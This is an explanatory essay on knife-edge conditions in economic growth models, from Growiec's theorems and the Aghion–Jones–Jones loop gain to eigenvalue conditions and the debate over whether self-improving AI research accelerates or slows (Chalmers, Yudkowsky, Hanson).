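The semi-endogenous model shows where the exact condition can sit. Let research effort be a fixed share of the population, L. Technology then grows at the rate g = δL^λ A^(φ−1), with the constant share absorbed into δ, and population grows at the constant rate n. The matrix is

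| | Derivative with respect to ln A | Derivative with respect to ln L |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of technology | −(1 − φ)g | λg |
| Growth rate of population | 0 | 0 |

The determinant is zero because the bottom row is zero, whatever the values of λ and φ. This is why Jones's model works for any φ below one. Its only knife-edge assumption is that population growth depends on neither population size nor technology.

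Now suppose that a 1% rise in population lowers the population growth rate by 0.05% of its value. The bottom right entry becomes −0.05n and the determinant becomes 0.05(1 − φ)gn. This is not zero, so there is no balanced growth path on which both technology and population grow. With λ = 0.6, φ = 0.5 and initial population growth of 2%, technology growth starts at 2.4% a year, falls to 2.3% after a century and 1.3% after a thousand years, and keeps falling towards zero. If population growth instead rises with population in the same proportion, the population becomes infinite after 1,000 years.

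Steady growth does not require the bottom row to be zero. Suppose 1% more people lowers the population growth rate by 0.06% of its value, while 1% better technology raises it by 0.05%. Since technology in this example grows 1.2 times as fast as population, the two effects cancel exactly and the determinant is again zero. No equation in this version looks linear by itself. The exact condition now applies to the relation between crowding and technology, so checking each exponent separately would miss it.

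### Curves other than the exponential

In a 2010 paper, Growiec showed that any sufficiently smooth growth pattern that a modeller specifies beforehand requires an exact condition. Economists therefore can't avoid such conditions by replacing steady exponential growth with a pattern that seems less demanding, such as the "regular growth" of Groth, Koch and Steger, in which the growth rate declines smoothly.

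Growiec writes the model as an equation F = 0 and takes a path that follows the desired pattern and solves the equation. Growiec then adds a small nonzero number ε, so that the equation becomes F + ε = 0. F is still zero on the old path, so the left-hand side equals ε and the path is no longer a solution. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, any model that allows the path has other models arbitrarily close to it that do not.

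The proof has a gap because it shows only that the old path fails, and the changed model might have another path of the same type. For example, if the pattern is "x gains the same amount every year" and the model is dx/dt = c, adding a small constant to c changes the yearly gain, but x still gains the same amount every year. A small change that varies with x would break the pattern, so the conclusion is right in this case even though the argument is incomplete. Bugajewski and Maćkowiak (2015), in *On knife-edge conditions with unbounded growth*, judged the available results "unclear and not correct" and set out to give the theory consistent foundations. Their main result is that knife-edge conditions are present whenever the desired pattern requires or implies unlimited long-run growth.

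Growiec also shows that several familiar curves become exponential when the variable is transformed. If x follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, the ratio x/(100 − x) grows exponentially. The ratio is 1 when x is 50, 9 when x is 90 and 99 when x is 99. A model in which x is exactly logistic therefore has this ratio growing at a constant rate, so it too needs an exact condition.

Double exponential growth works in a similar way. It comes from the equation

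dx/dt = gx ln x

in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of x, and ln x itself grows exponentially. If x starts at 2.7 and initially grows 10% a year, its growth rate reaches 100% after 23 years, when x is about 22,000, and 1,000% after 46 years. But x never becomes infinite at any finite date. Growiec uses this example to correct Solow, who had written in 1994 that capital becomes infinite in finite time whenever its growth rate rises with its level.

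Generalising the pattern changes the exact condition but does not remove it. Under the rule for regular growth, the yearly percentage fall in the growth rate is proportional to the growth rate itself. Growiec relaxes this rule by making the fall proportional to some power of the growth rate. Suppose growth starts at 10% a year and the growth rate initially falls by 1% of its value a year. If the power is one, x rises without limit. If it is 0.5, x approaches a ceiling about 485 million times its starting value. The wider family includes both outcomes, but it is still defined by an exact formula, which a slightly different model would violate. However many free parameters are added, no formula covers every possible model.

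### A small term that changes everything later

A path that is no longer exactly exponential may still look exponential when measured. Growiec therefore proved a theorem about bifurcations, which are changes in the kind of behaviour a model produces. The theorem covers any model in which some variable grows without limit but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Adding a suitable term with an arbitrarily small coefficient makes the variable become infinite in finite time, and subtracting the same term keeps it below some ceiling.

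For exponential growth, a quadratic term is enough:

dx/dt = gx + ηx²

Here η is a small constant, and the growth rate is g + ηx. If x starts at 1 and η is a millionth of g, the extra term ηx is at first too small to detect in any measurement of an economy or a technology. The growth rate doubles only when x reaches a million. The table shows the result for g = 10%.

| Years elapsed | x with the term subtracted | x with no extra term | x with the term added |
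|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 100 | 21,600 | 22,000 | 22,500 |
| 120 | 140,000 | 163,000 | 194,000 |
| 130 | 307,000 | 442,000 | 793,000 |
| 138 | 496,000 | 985,000 | 64 million |
| 150 | 766,000 | 3.3 million | infinite |
| 200 | 998,000 | 485 million | infinite |

For a century the three paths differ by only a few percent. With the term added, the growth rate doubles after 131 years, and x becomes infinite seven years later, about when the pure exponential reaches a million. With the term subtracted, the equation is logistic and x levels off at a million.

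The explosion depends on continuous time. If x changes once a year, it takes finitely many steps by any given date, and each step adds a finite amount, so x stays finite. Growiec accepts that this part of the theorem does not carry over to discrete time, and Ord makes the same point about AI systems that improve in separate rounds. The discrete version of the example still grows much faster than exponentially, since the number of digits in x eventually almost doubles every year. Subtracting the term instead of adding it still gives x a ceiling.

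The theorem also allows the extra term to be a higher power than a square, and Growiec notes that a high enough power makes the explosion happen as early as one likes. If x^100 replaces x² in the example, with the same tiny coefficient, the extra term overtakes the original one when x has risen by only 15%, which takes less than a year and a half.

This makes the theorem look stronger than it is, because a term with a small coefficient can still be large. At x = 2, the term with the 100th power is more than a hundred sextillion times as large as the original one. Even the quadratic term is as large as the original when x is a million. Growiec's theorem about arbitrary patterns uses a stricter standard, under which a change is small only if it is small at every level of x. Such changes cannot overturn exponential growth in dx/dt = gx. Adding a small positive constant c to the right-hand side,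 for example, makes the growth rate g + c/x, which falls toward g as x rises. The path is no longer exactly exponential, but it gets closer to exponential over time.

The practical question is therefore which extra terms are plausible. A small quadratic term often is. In a population, for instance, it could represent crowding, which depends on how often individuals compete with each other. It is much harder to think of a process that would add a 100th power.

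### Empty interiors and probabilities

A set with an empty interior can still have a high probability. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 have an empty interior, because every interval, however short, contains a fraction, but a number drawn at random from that range is irrational with probability one. The opposite can happen with sets that are large in the topological sense, which mathematicians call generic. *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence* (2008) points out that a generic set of numbers between 0 and 1 may have a total length of zero, and so a probability of zero.

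For a single parameter such as p, the two ideas give the same result. Anyone whose beliefs are spread smoothly over a range of values gives p = 1 a probability of zero, but they also give zero probability to exactly 0.7 and exactly 1.3. In this sense, Li is right that the equalities needed for policy-driven growth hold only on a "measure-zero" set of parameter values, and the same would be true of any other exact values.

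Growiec's 2010 theorems concern whole functions, which makes probability harder to define, because the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions and no natural equivalent of length or volume. *Prevalence* is a substitute in which a set of functions is "shy" if there is a way of making random changes that has zero probability of producing a function in the set, whichever function one starts from.

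Exact proportionality is negligible by this standard too. If we add a multiple of some fixed curve that is not proportional to A, such as A², to the right side of any equation dA/dt = f(A), at most one multiple can make the total exactly proportional to A. Two different multiples could both do so only if the curve were proportional to A. A multiple drawn uniformly at random from a range therefore has zero probability of producing exact proportionality.

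But real processes do not come from random draws of this kind. Radioactive decay is proportional to the number of atoms to very high accuracy because each atom decays independently of the others. Someone who knew this would be wrong to assign zero probability to an exponent of exactly one. The zeros in Jones's population row could be justified in the same way if each person's chances of having a child or dying did not depend on how many other people there are. A definition based on empty interiors does not distinguish the absence of a causal link from a numerical coincidence, even though the first may have a good explanation.

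Ord makes a related point about double exponential growth. If one assumes that dA/dt is a power of A and draws the power at random, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity appears to be impossible. Ord objects that this conclusion comes mostly from the assumed formula. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because each benefits slightly from the others' work. Progress is then proportional to A log A, which produces double exponential growth. Anyone who takes this mechanism seriously should give it some probability, even if very few of the possible functions have this form. Ord still thinks the required conditions are narrow, since duplicated work or harder discoveries could easily break them.

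### Exact curves and broad claims

Since the 2010 theorems, exponential growth no longer looks unusual in requiring an exact condition. A model that predicts an exactly logistic or quadratic path requires one too. Jones's critique had been uncomfortable for growth theory because the requirement seemed specific to exponential growth. Someone who rejects steady exponential growth for this reason alone would also have to reject every other precise curve.

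Broad claims do not depend on an exact parameter value. "The growth rate is rising" is true at p = 1.1 and remains true at 1.09 and 1.11. "The path is S-shaped and has a ceiling" is also a broad claim. If the factor x in the logistic equation dx/dt = kx(100 − x) is replaced with x^1.01, the path is no longer exactly logistic, but it is still S-shaped and levels off at 100. Comparing "growth is exactly exponential" with "growth accelerates" therefore unfairly favors the second claim, because it covers a range of models while the first covers a single curve. It would be fairer to compare "growth accelerates noticeably" with "growth stays close to exponential for the period in question", since both hold over a range of values.

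Even the claim that p exceeds one is robust only over a limited range of A. Suppose technology initially grows 10% a year with p = 1.1, and subtract a quadratic term with a coefficient one millionth that of the main term. The growth rate still rises for a long time, reaching 32% when A is about 360,000 times its starting level. It then falls, and A levels off at about 4.6 million times its starting level. The small term hardly affects the early acceleration, but it prevents the singularity. Small errors in the equation can therefore matter less for a forecast that growth will accelerate over the next thousandfold improvement than for a forecast about the infinite future.

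### Three readings of the result

Growiec offers three ways to interpret the theorems and does not choose between them. One, which Growiec associates with Temple, is that growth economics should study only finite periods. Over a finite period, small changes in a model may have only moderate effects, but the effects grow quickly as the period gets longer. Growiec says we do not know whether the divergence would appear in "5 or in 555 years", and that a model is probably flawed in the first case but not in the second.

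In the quadratic example, the answer seems to depend heavily on what is growing. If η is about 1/130,000 of g, an economy growing 2% a year takes roughly 555 years to double its growth rate, while a technology that triples every year takes about ten.

Growiec also takes this to mean that knife-edge conditions are a poor basis for criticising models, since every model built to reproduce a regular pattern has one. When one model contains another as a special case, economists could instead prefer the more general one. They would then choose a model that allows any φ over one that fixes φ at one. But this rule cannot rank most rival theories, because neither contains the other. For example, a theory in which skills drive growth is not a special case of one in which population does. Growiec suggests that statistical tests on real data might rank such theories.

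The harshest reading is that economists use the wrong method. They observe a smooth pattern in national data and then design equations to produce it, which Growiec compares to reverse engineering. They could instead measure how individual firms, workers and researchers behave, and then calculate the combined result. Such a model might produce nearly steady growth without anyone having built it in. But it would still contain measurement errors, and small errors about individuals can add up to a large error about the distant future.

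Growiec concludes that the knife-edge idea may be too general to choose between explanations of growth, but can still show where a model's "growth engine" lies and which disturbances would threaten it most. Since every model of steady growth needs some condition to hold exactly, Jones's preference for population as the explanation must rest on evidence that the population grows in proportion to its size more reliably than the stock of ideas does.

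## The threshold when several feedback loops interact

Growiec's theorem shows that steady growth in a model with several variables requires an exact condition. It does not cover what happens when the condition fails, which depends on how strongly the variables boost one another's growth. For example, better technology makes an economy richer, a richer economy can afford more machines, and some of those machines help improve technology. Economists have worked out how strong these links must be for growth to accelerate, first for ideas and capital and more recently for AI research.

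### Ideas and capital

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, solved the case of two variables in 2019. Output depends on ideas (A), capital (K) and a constant workforce, and the economy invests a fixed share of it in new capital. Capital also helps to produce ideas. With everything constant folded into s and c, the equations are

dK/dt = sA^σ K^α

dA/dt = cK^β A^φ

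Here σ is the elasticity of output with respect to ideas, α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, and β is the elasticity of discovery with respect to capital. The first equation omits capital depreciation, which does not change the threshold.

Following a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, Aghion and colleagues interpret α and β as degrees of automation. Machines can do a share α of the tasks involved in producing goods and a share β of the tasks involved in research. People do the rest, and the number of people does not grow.

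Suppose ideas rise by 1% above the path they would otherwise have followed, and stay there. Output rises by σ percent. Investment rises with it, so capital eventually rises by σ percent too, which raises output by a further ασ percent, which raises capital again. These rounds add up to

σ + ασ + α²σ + … = σ/(1 − α)

so 1% more ideas eventually means σ/(1 − α) percent more capital. By the same reasoning, 1% more capital eventually means β/(1 − φ) percent more ideas. The product of the two is the loop gain:

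γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)]

A 1% improvement in ideas therefore produces a further improvement of γ percent after one trip around the loop. If γ is below one, each trip adds less than the last and growth slows. If γ is above one, each trip adds more, and both variables become infinite at a finite date. Growth is steadily exponential only if γ is exactly one.

When α, β and φ are all one half, γ is 2σ, so the threshold is σ = 1/2. At that value both equations have the form √(A × K), and doubling both variables doubles the progress of each. But neither variable could sustain exponential growth alone. If ideas are fixed, capital has an exponent of one half, so its growth rate falls towards zero. The same is true of ideas if capital is fixed.

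Growth can accelerate very slowly even when the loop gain γ is above one. At σ = 0.6, γ is 1.2, but on the path where both growth rates rise in step, ideas grow as if they had a single exponent of 1.05. If they start out growing 2% a year, the singularity is 1,000 years away. At σ = 1, γ is 2, the equivalent exponent is 1.25, and the singularity is 200 years away from the same starting rate.

Below the threshold, the loop multiplies growth that comes from outside. If the workforce and the number of researchers both grow at rate n, technology growth settles at

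g = (λ + β)n / [(1 − φ)(1 − γ)]

where λ is again the effort exponent. With λ also one half and population growth of 1% a year, technology would grow 2% a year if ideas did nothing for capital. A loop gain of 0.5 doubles that to 4%, and a loop gain of 0.9 raises it to 20%. The path is stable in each case, as in Jones's semi-endogenous model, although the growth rate becomes extremely sensitive to γ near one.

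### Which tasks machines take over

Because γ can exceed one while α and β are both below one, an economy could reach a singularity without automating everything. This result depends on the Cobb–Douglas form of the equations, in which plentiful machines can make up for scarce people. Aghion and colleagues find that if tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the tasks left to people hold growth back until machines can do all of them.

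At the other extreme, suppose machines do all the research and people make all the goods, so that β = 1 and α = 0. If output is proportional to ideas, σ is one and the loop gain is 1/(1 − φ), which exceeds one only if φ is positive. Fully automated research would then speed up growth only if past discoveries make new ones easier on balance. Aghion and colleagues note that an AI system might absorb far more existing knowledge than any person could. That would remove one reason research gets harder, but earlier researchers would still have already made the easy discoveries.

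Automating the production of goods instead strengthens the channel from ideas to capital, without limit as α approaches one. At α = 1, output is AK and capital grows at a rate proportional to A, so capital's growth rate keeps rising even if A improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. They use "Type II" for a singularity.

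Trammell and Korinek find a similar asymmetry in a review of the literature on AI and growth. Fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about alone. The loop gain partly explains this asymmetry. With φ = −2, which Jones considers roughly consistent with American data, the channel from capital to ideas has a strength of only one third even if machines do all the research. With σ = 1, growth then accelerates only if machines can also do more than two thirds of the tasks in goods production.

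### A faulty proof and its replacement

Aghion and colleagues published the correct condition, γ > 1, in 2019, but their proof contained an error. They multiplied the two growth rates together and used a chain of inequalities to argue that the growth rate of ideas must exceed a positive power of A, which would force a singularity. The economist Philip Trammell noticed that the last step does not follow and wrote a correct proof.

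In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) recalls that he had always suspected there was a cleaner proof and had kept the problem as a test for AI models. In December 2025 he gave it to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. He published the model's proof in January 2026, adding that he wished he had thought of it himself in 2017.

The proof begins by changing the units in which the model measures each variable. Let k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). When one differentiates k, the factor K^α in the capital equation cancels, and the same happens to A^φ in the equation for ideas. Up to constants, what remains is

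dk/dt = a^n, with n = σ/(1 − φ)

da/dt = k^m, with m = β/(1 − α)

Each variable's progress now depends only on the other variable, and the product mn is the loop gain γ.

Eliminating k between the two equations shows that, once a is large enough, da/dt is at least a constant times a^η, where

η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

This is the self-improvement equation with η in place of p, so a becomes infinite in finite time if η is above one. η is above one when m(n + 1) > m + 1, which simplifies to mn > 1. When α, β and φ are one half and σ is 0.6, n is 1.2, m is 1 and η is 1.1. Because a is the square root of A, the exponent for A is half as far from one, which gives the 1.05 found earlier.

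The proof covers depreciation in a short remark. Depreciation grows only in proportion to capital, so it cannot stop a feedback that is stronger than proportional. An extreme case supports this. If capital wears out so fast that investment only replaces it, k stays proportional to a^n. The equation for ideas then becomes da/dt = a^(mn), up to a constant factor, and the threshold is again a loop gain of one.

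### AI research on fixed hardware

A feedback loop through the whole economy is slow because it requires building machines. The loop within AI research may be much shorter. If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, research effort is proportional to A. The exponent p is then λ + φ, and growth accelerates when the returns to research exceed one.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. The same hardware then runs two AI researchers, who write two papers a month. Growth from there depends on how many papers the second doubling needs. The table gives three cases and the exponents they imply.

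| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Returns to research | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 | 1.42 |

Research gets harder in every case. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for a doubling grows faster than the number of AI researchers, which also doubles each time. In the last case, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

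Growth can be fast even while it is slowing. If software efficiency is doubling every month when full automation arrives, and the returns to research are 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before. Forethought calculates that software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. With returns of 3, each doubling would take 37% less time than the last, and the fifth would take about five days.

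This difference does not appear when people do the research, even if the returns are the same. For example, suppose the number of researchers grows 20% a year in two fields, with returns of 0.8 in the first (λ = 0.4, φ = 0.5) and 1.2 in the second (λ = 0.6, φ = 0.5). Human effort does not depend on A, so p equals φ, or 0.5, in both fields. Technology improves steadily, at 16% a year in the first field and 24% in the second. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows in both.

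Once AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, p is 0.9 in the first field and 1.1 in the second. Progress then slows in the first and accelerates in the second, although nothing about the ideas has changed. The returns to research, which only set the speed of steady growth when humans did the work, now determine what kind of growth occurs. Forethought uses this connection to argue that data on human researchers can help predict the effects of automation. The inference holds only if AI systems face the same returns as the people they replace.

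Partial automation lies between the two. If research effort has a constant elasticity β with respect to AI labour, and people supply the rest, p becomes φ + λβ. Growth then accelerates only if β times the returns to research exceeds one. In the second field β would have to be above 0.83, so an AI system that contributes half of the research effort, in the sense that β = 0.5, would fall well short of the threshold.

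### Multiplying along a path and adding across paths

Algorithmic efficiency differs from capability, and an AI company can improve its algorithms in more than one way. Cunningham and colleagues diagram these routes with arrows from inputs to outputs, each labelled with an elasticity. In their basic model, human research labour and existing algorithmic efficiency both contribute to further efficiency gains. Only efficiency forms a feedback loop, and φ is the strength of that loop.

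In their baseline model, better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems are better at improving algorithms. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5%. Along this path the elasticities multiply, so 1% more efficiency speeds up progress by 0.4%. If φ is 0.5, the direct path contributes another 0.5%. The effects of separate paths add, giving a total elasticity of 0.9:

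total elasticity = φ + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on progress)

This total replaces p. At 0.9, growth slows, which Cunningham and colleagues call fizzling out. If AI systems become more useful to researchers, so that a 1% rise in capability speeds up progress by 0.7%, the total rises to 1.06 and growth accelerates.

One can also divide the capability path by 1 − φ, which gives a loop gain of 0.8 in the first case and 1.12 in the second. As with returns to research, the two measures differ but always fall on the same side of one if φ is below one.

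Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that these elasticities are constant. A total above one means only that growth is accelerating now, and a shortage of people, data or computing power could later lower the total. In their rough calibration, the total is currently below one.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones lie on the loop in the diagram, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities do not. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1, but each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the link from efficiency to broad capability by 0.2%. The growth rate of efficiency then rises, but broad capability grows as if the total were 0.9, so its growth rate falls. A lack of training data outside research could cause this split.

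### An eigenvalue in place of the exponent

The sum works only when one quantity accumulates. In a larger model, AI capability brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, and these also accumulate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for any number of such quantities. They model a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

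Their condition uses a table of elasticities, or matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in the row's quantity speeds up when the column's quantity rises by 1%, after tracing all the immediate effects. Here is an invented example with two technologies:

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress speeds up by | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Chip progress speeds up by | 0.2% | 0.6% |

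Suppose software improves by 2% and chips by 1%. Software progress speeds up by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2%, and chip progress by 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1%. Progress in each technology speeds up by the same percentage as the technology improves, so neither growth rate changes.

When a matrix rescales a combination of changes without altering its proportions, the scaling factor is called an eigenvalue. The combination of 2% and 1% is multiplied by one, so one is an eigenvalue of this matrix. The other eigenvalue is 0.2, and it belongs to a combination in which software improves while chips get worse. The larger eigenvalue, called the dominant eigenvalue, determines what happens in the long run, because growth pushes the two technologies towards the proportions that go with it.

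When the two diagonal entries are equal, as here, the dominant eigenvalue is the diagonal entry plus the square root of the product of the other two:

0.6 + √(0.8 × 0.2) = 1

Davidson and colleagues find that growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix exceeds one. With a single technology, the matrix has one entry, p, which is also its eigenvalue, so the original condition is a special case. If 1% better software speeds up chip progress by 0.3% instead of 0.2%, the eigenvalue rises to 1.09 and growth accelerates. At 0.1%, the eigenvalue is 0.88 and growth slows.

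Aghion and colleagues' economy fits the same scheme. Its matrix has rows (φ, β) for ideas and (σ, α) for capital. With φ, β and α at 0.5 and σ at 0.6, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.5 + √0.3, or about 1.05, and the loop gain is 1.2. Both exceed one, because the two conditions are equivalent for two variables when φ and α are below one.

Jones's semi-endogenous model also has a dominant eigenvalue of exactly one whenever φ is below one. If the research workforce is a fixed share of a population that grows in proportion to its size, the rows of the elasticity matrix are (φ, λ) for technology and (0, 1) for population, so the eigenvalues are φ and 1. The eigenvalue of one comes entirely from the population equation. Having such an eigenvalue is equivalent to Growiec's condition, since his matrix is singular precisely when the elasticity matrix has an eigenvalue of one.

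### Weak loops in combination

The boundary between acceleration and slowdown stays sharp when more variables are added, as Growiec's theorem already implied. For a two-by-two matrix, the combinations of the four entries that give a dominant eigenvalue of exactly one form a surface, and growth accelerates on one side of it and slows on the other.

Interaction does change how strong each loop has to be. In the software and chip example, each technology's own exponent is only 0.6, so a researcher who studied either one alone would correctly conclude that it cannot sustain its own growth. Together, the two would sustain their growth if the links between them were slightly stronger than in the table. Extra positive links can only raise the dominant eigenvalue or leave it unchanged, so a model that omits some of them can make acceleration look harder to reach than it is.

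Cunningham and colleagues apply Davidson and colleagues' condition to an AI developer whose revenue pays for computing power and data. If φ is below one, growth accelerates when the strengths of three channels add up to more than one. The table gives each channel's strength for a set of illustrative values, with φ at 0.5. Capability rises by 0.5% with 1% more efficiency, and by another 0.5% with 1% more of both training compute and data. A 1% increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5% and raises revenue by 0.6%, and a 1% increase in research compute also speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5%.

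| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and these improve algorithms | 0.5 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 0.5 |
| More capable systems earn revenue, which pays for training compute and data | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Revenue pays for experiments and for running AI researchers | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 0.3 |

Any two of the channels add up to less than one, but all three add up to 1.1, so growth accelerates. The second channel does not involve algorithms, because a company can improve its systems by spending its revenue on larger training runs. If capability brought in no extra revenue, the second and third channels would vanish, leaving only the 0.5 from the first.

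Davidson and colleagues' simulation relies on the same effect. With parameters matched to recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The timing depends on the calibration and on the equations continuing to hold, but the result illustrates how much a small contribution from other sectors can matter when the software loop is already strong.

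The eigenvalue determines whether growth rates rise or fall, but not how quickly. New software can run on existing hardware within days, but a chip factory takes years to build, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. In the example, a forecast for the next few months should therefore rely mostly on the first channel. That channel is below the threshold, so growth could slow at first and accelerate only once computers bought with the revenue are running.

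## Must self-improving AI speed up or slow down?

Several writers on AI have concluded that a system which improves itself is unlikely to do so at a steady rate. Their reasoning resembles Jones's criticism of growth theory, but they use it to make a forecast. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The speed of progress is proportional to some power p of the system's current capability, so that dA/dt = kA^p.
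2. The exponent p stays the same over the range of capability that matters.
3. Inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers and new computers, do not offset the feedback.
4. Nothing makes p = 1 more likely than nearby values such as 0.9 or 1.1.

If all four are true, steady exponential growth is unlikely, and the growth rate will rise or fall as AI systems get better.

The premise about outside inputs matters mostly for the prediction of a slowdown. As in Jones's semi-endogenous model, growth can stay steady with the exponent p below one if outside inputs keep growing. If p is 0.9, λ is 0.5 and the computing power used for AI research grows 10% a year, the growth rate of efficiency settles at 50% a year. If p is above one, growing inputs only make the acceleration come sooner. The premise of a stable exponent matters for both predictions, because growth can speed up for a while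 and slow down later if p changes.

### Each machine designs a better one

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the basic argument to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

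The conclusion is stronger than Good's reasoning supports. Good describes a series of machines, each better than the last, but a series can keep rising and still approach a ceiling. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 8% better than the second, and each later gain is a fifth smaller than the one before. No machine will then be more than 63% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, noting that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the self-improvement loop runs short of some other input.

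Chalmers's proportionality thesis fills this gap by holding that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 50 generations, intelligence reaches 117 times the human level.

This is exponential growth per generation, so the thesis implies an exponent of exactly one for intelligence, as Romer's model does for ideas. Steady growth is just as sensitive here to small departures from that value. The thesis does not specify how long a generation takes. If every generation takes a year, growth is steady, and it accelerates in calendar time only if more intelligent machines produce their successors sooner.

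Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps "the most promising way to resist" the argument for an explosion. In 2012 he replied to 26 commentaries on the article and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

### The soft-takeoff keyhole

Two years earlier, in *Hard Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that AI would almost certainly not improve at a steady pace. Once a system's output feeds back into its own design, he wrote, progress should either peter out or "go FOOM", meaning that the system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. A gentle rise would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", a narrow possibility he called the soft-takeoff keyhole.

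His post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the day before, explains the idea with a bond that pays $10 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. Feeding the output back in replaces y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y), which can change the shape of the curve.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) applies this to computer chips. Suppose chips double in speed every 18 months, and the engineers who design them become software that runs on the chips. After the first doubling the engineers think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work takes nine calendar months. The doubling after that takes four and a half months, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. Chip speed then follows the self-improvement equation with p = 2. Yudkowsky did not consider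 the scenario realistic and expected physical limits to end the process.

The calculation assumes that a fixed number of engineers would keep doubling chip speed every 18 months of their own time, which is again Romer's φ = 1. If past doublings also required more and more engineers, φ is below one and p is below two. Yudkowsky himself raised this possibility in the same debate, when he asked whether growing investment with diminishing returns would explain the chip data equally well.

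Whether the growth rate rises or falls depends on how the engineers' progress would unfold over time if their own computers never got faster. Suppose a fixed staff working at a constant speed would add the same amount to chip speed every year. Running that staff on its own chips then produces exactly exponential growth. If the staff's progress would have been quadratic, growth accelerates to a singularity. If it would have risen only as the square root of time, the growth rate falls. Ord credits the comparison of the linear and quadratic cases to Hans Moravec, who worked on such models around 2000.

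Yudkowsky thought history had nearly ruled out steady exponential growth. Natural selection had improved brains at a linear or slightly accelerating pace without itself changing much, and human brains had then improved technology exponentially without changing much either. He concluded that using that technology to improve the brains themselves should produce faster than exponential growth. But the number of researchers rose along with technology, so the historical curve does not show what a constant number of brains would have achieved.

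He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. At 0.9994 the reaction dies out, and at 1.0006 the number of neutrons doubles after about 1,156 generations, which can take a tenth of a second. The comparison is misleading about the shape of growth. The neutrons multiply exponentially at 1.0006, as they do at 1.1 or 2. The critical value of one separates growth from decline, whereas p = 1 separates accelerating growth from slowing growth. A chain reaction has p = 1 throughout its early stages, because each neutron acts independently of the others.

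### Hanson's replies

In *Is the City-ularity Near?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2010) compares minds to cities. A deep theory of cities could in principle start a spiral of improvement, since each improvement makes a city more attractive and so raises the gains from the next. Nobody expects this, because a city works well when people get many details right, and every change has costs. Hanson thinks minds also improve best in gradual steps, since their parts depend on one another in complicated ways too.

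*Why AI May Not Foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about thinking that is divided evenly among many modules. If ten modules work in turn and one becomes ten times faster, the system speeds up by only 10%. Large gains then require improvements to nearly all the modules, and a few that are hard to improve can hold the system back.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson accepted that a model with positive feedback could produce accelerating growth towards infinity, but said the loop would have to be "much stronger than contrary muting effects". He said of the chip example that growth factors can reinforce one another without causing acceleration, and that it left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop with weak returns need not take off. They agreed on much of the mathematics but disagreed about how strong the feedback would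 be.

Yudkowsky cited the visible flaws in human thinking, which an AI could correct, as evidence of strong feedback. Hanson replied that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. Flaws show that better designs exist, but p depends on how quickly designers can find those designs and how much each one helps them find the next.

Some of the disagreement was about the pace of growth, which the constant k controls, rather than about p. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that in dy/dt = my the constant m can take any value, so there is no narrow keyhole between slow and fast. Yudkowsky told another critic that the AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole", meaning that to humans it will seem either stuck or explosive. The knife-edge at p = 1 does not support this claim, which is separate from the one about diminishing returns. An AI that doubles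 its capability every day is growing steadily, but too fast for people to keep up. Growth that starts at 2% a year with p = 1.1 stays slow for centuries even though it is accelerating.

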